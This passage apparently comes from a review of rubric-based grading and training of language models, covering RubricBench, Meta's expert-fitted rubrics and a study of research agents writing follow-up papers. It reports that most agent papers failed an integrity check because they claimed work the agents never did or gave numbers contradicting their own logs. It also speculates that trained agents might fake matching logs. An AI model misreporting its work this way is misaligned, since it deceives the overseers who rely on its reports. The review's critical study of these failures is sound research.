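To separate the rubric's effect from the grader's in such cases, *RubricBench* (2026) had the same people judge the same 100 pairs of answers with different rubrics. They identified the better answer 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by a Gemini model, not far above guessing. The same change lowered Gemini's own accuracy from 83.0% to 54.0%. Better graders would not have helped much, since people also judged poorly with the Gemini-written rubrics.

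RubricBench is unusually hard because its creators deliberately filled it with challenging examples, according to *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a method for generating and refining rubrics. On four other benchmarks, Rubricon's results had an average correlation of 0.428 with those of human rubrics, better than the other methods tested but still modest. In *RUBAS* (2026), a project on training agents to act safely, people revised model-written rubrics for 200 tasks. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, so the originals had probably let some unsafe behaviour pass.

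### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

Meta's solution is to adjust the rubrics until they favour the experts:

1. The researchers collect passages by experts and have a model write an alternative to each.
2. A model writes rubrics, and a grader uses them to score both versions.
3. The researchers revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages score higher.
4. They train a model on the resulting rubrics, then repeat the process with the improved model's writing.

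Step 3 changes the general instructions, so the method can produce rubrics for papers not used to develop it. In a preliminary test on sections from five such papers, seven rounds of revision raised the experts' average lead from −4.2 to +2.76. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents this kind of training as a way to make research agents communicate better with people.

The method assumes that the published passage is always the better one. Five papers are also too few to rule out that the new criteria reward habits typical of published papers instead of what makes them good. If so, training would teach the model those habits.

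The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 paper sections. They scaled scores so that expert writing gets 10, and the best version of the model reached 9.60 on the hardest of three learned rubrics. In blind comparisons with the untrained model, team members preferred the trained model's writing for 16 of 18 sections of their own papers, and readers preferred it for 19 of 20 short stories.

Those 38 judgments make it likely that training improved the writing. The team members knew their papers well enough to spot a misleading summary, but they had also designed the method and might have recognised the style it produces. More importantly, both tests compared the trained model with its untrained version, not with the experts. The only evidence that the model nearly matches expert writing therefore comes from the learned rubrics, which the researchers admit may be biased in the model's favour.

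The method worked much less well for Wikipedia articles. Training raised the score from 2.7 to only 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. The researchers partly blame the limits of the model that did the grading during training.

### Passing a scientist's minimum conditions

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes a more modest approach to evaluating full research papers. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own work and stated what a successful paper would have to establish. Claude Opus 5 drafted rubrics from these conditions, and the scientists reviewed and edited them. The agents received all the conditions in advance, along with the original paper, its code and its data.

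Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. A separate integrity rubric rejected 114 of them, most often because the paper claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra graded the work and could inspect the code and logs as well as the paper. Many of these papers look like real follow-ups, so a grader that read only the text could have given them much more credit.

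The conditions are necessary for good science, so a paper that fails one, for example by inventing results, falls short whatever its other qualities. Meeting them all would be weaker evidence, since a paper could be honest and complete but still uninteresting. No paper has met them all, so nobody can yet check whether the scientists would want to publish one that did. The agents were also not trained on these rubrics. An agent trained on them might learn to do the work it reports, or just to produce logs that match its claims.

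### Evidence by kind of task

The table sets the evidence from fixed outputs beside the evidence from trained models, including some results from earlier sections.

| Kind of task | Fixed outputs | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Code patches | Scores mostly agree with hidden tests | Raghavendra and colleagues trained no model |
| Actions in everyday apps | No separate comparison | Unit-test results improved |
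| Machine-learning research plans | A jury of models agreed weakly with experts | Experts preferred the trained model, but found its plans less feasible |
| Sections of academic papers | Ordinary rubrics preferred machine-written text to the experts' | Authors preferred the trained model in a small test with expert-aligned rubrics |
| Medical answers | Good graders roughly match experts on single criteria | HealthBench scores rose, but language models judging without a rubric preferred the untrained model |
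| Spreadsheets, slides and memos | Graders match bankers on most criteria | Dücker and colleagues trained no agent with their graders |
| Complete research papers | No paper met all the scientists' conditions | Lee and colleagues trained no agent |

Rubric scores have agreed best with outside measures on tasks such as code and apps, where the result either works or doesn't. The coding rubrics also include criteria against unnecessary edits, which most rubrics for written answers lack. For plans and prose, the scores reflect coverage fairly well but don't account for the value of leaving things out. Experts found research plans written after training more complete but needlessly complex, and the paper rubrics penalised deliberate omissions.

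Human comparisons of trained agents are even rarer, and some don't isolate the effect of rubric training. Zhu and colleagues found that human evaluators slightly preferred their research agent's reports to DR Tulu's, but both agents had already been trained on rubrics, so the preference can't show whether that training improved either agent's reports.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns agents that produce professional documents. GDPval has experts compare finished work blind, and the same method could be used to compare spreadsheets and memos an agent produced before rubric training with ones it produced at several points during training. If the experts' preference for the later work stopped growing while the rubric score kept rising, developers would know roughly when the score had stopped measuring the quality of the work.
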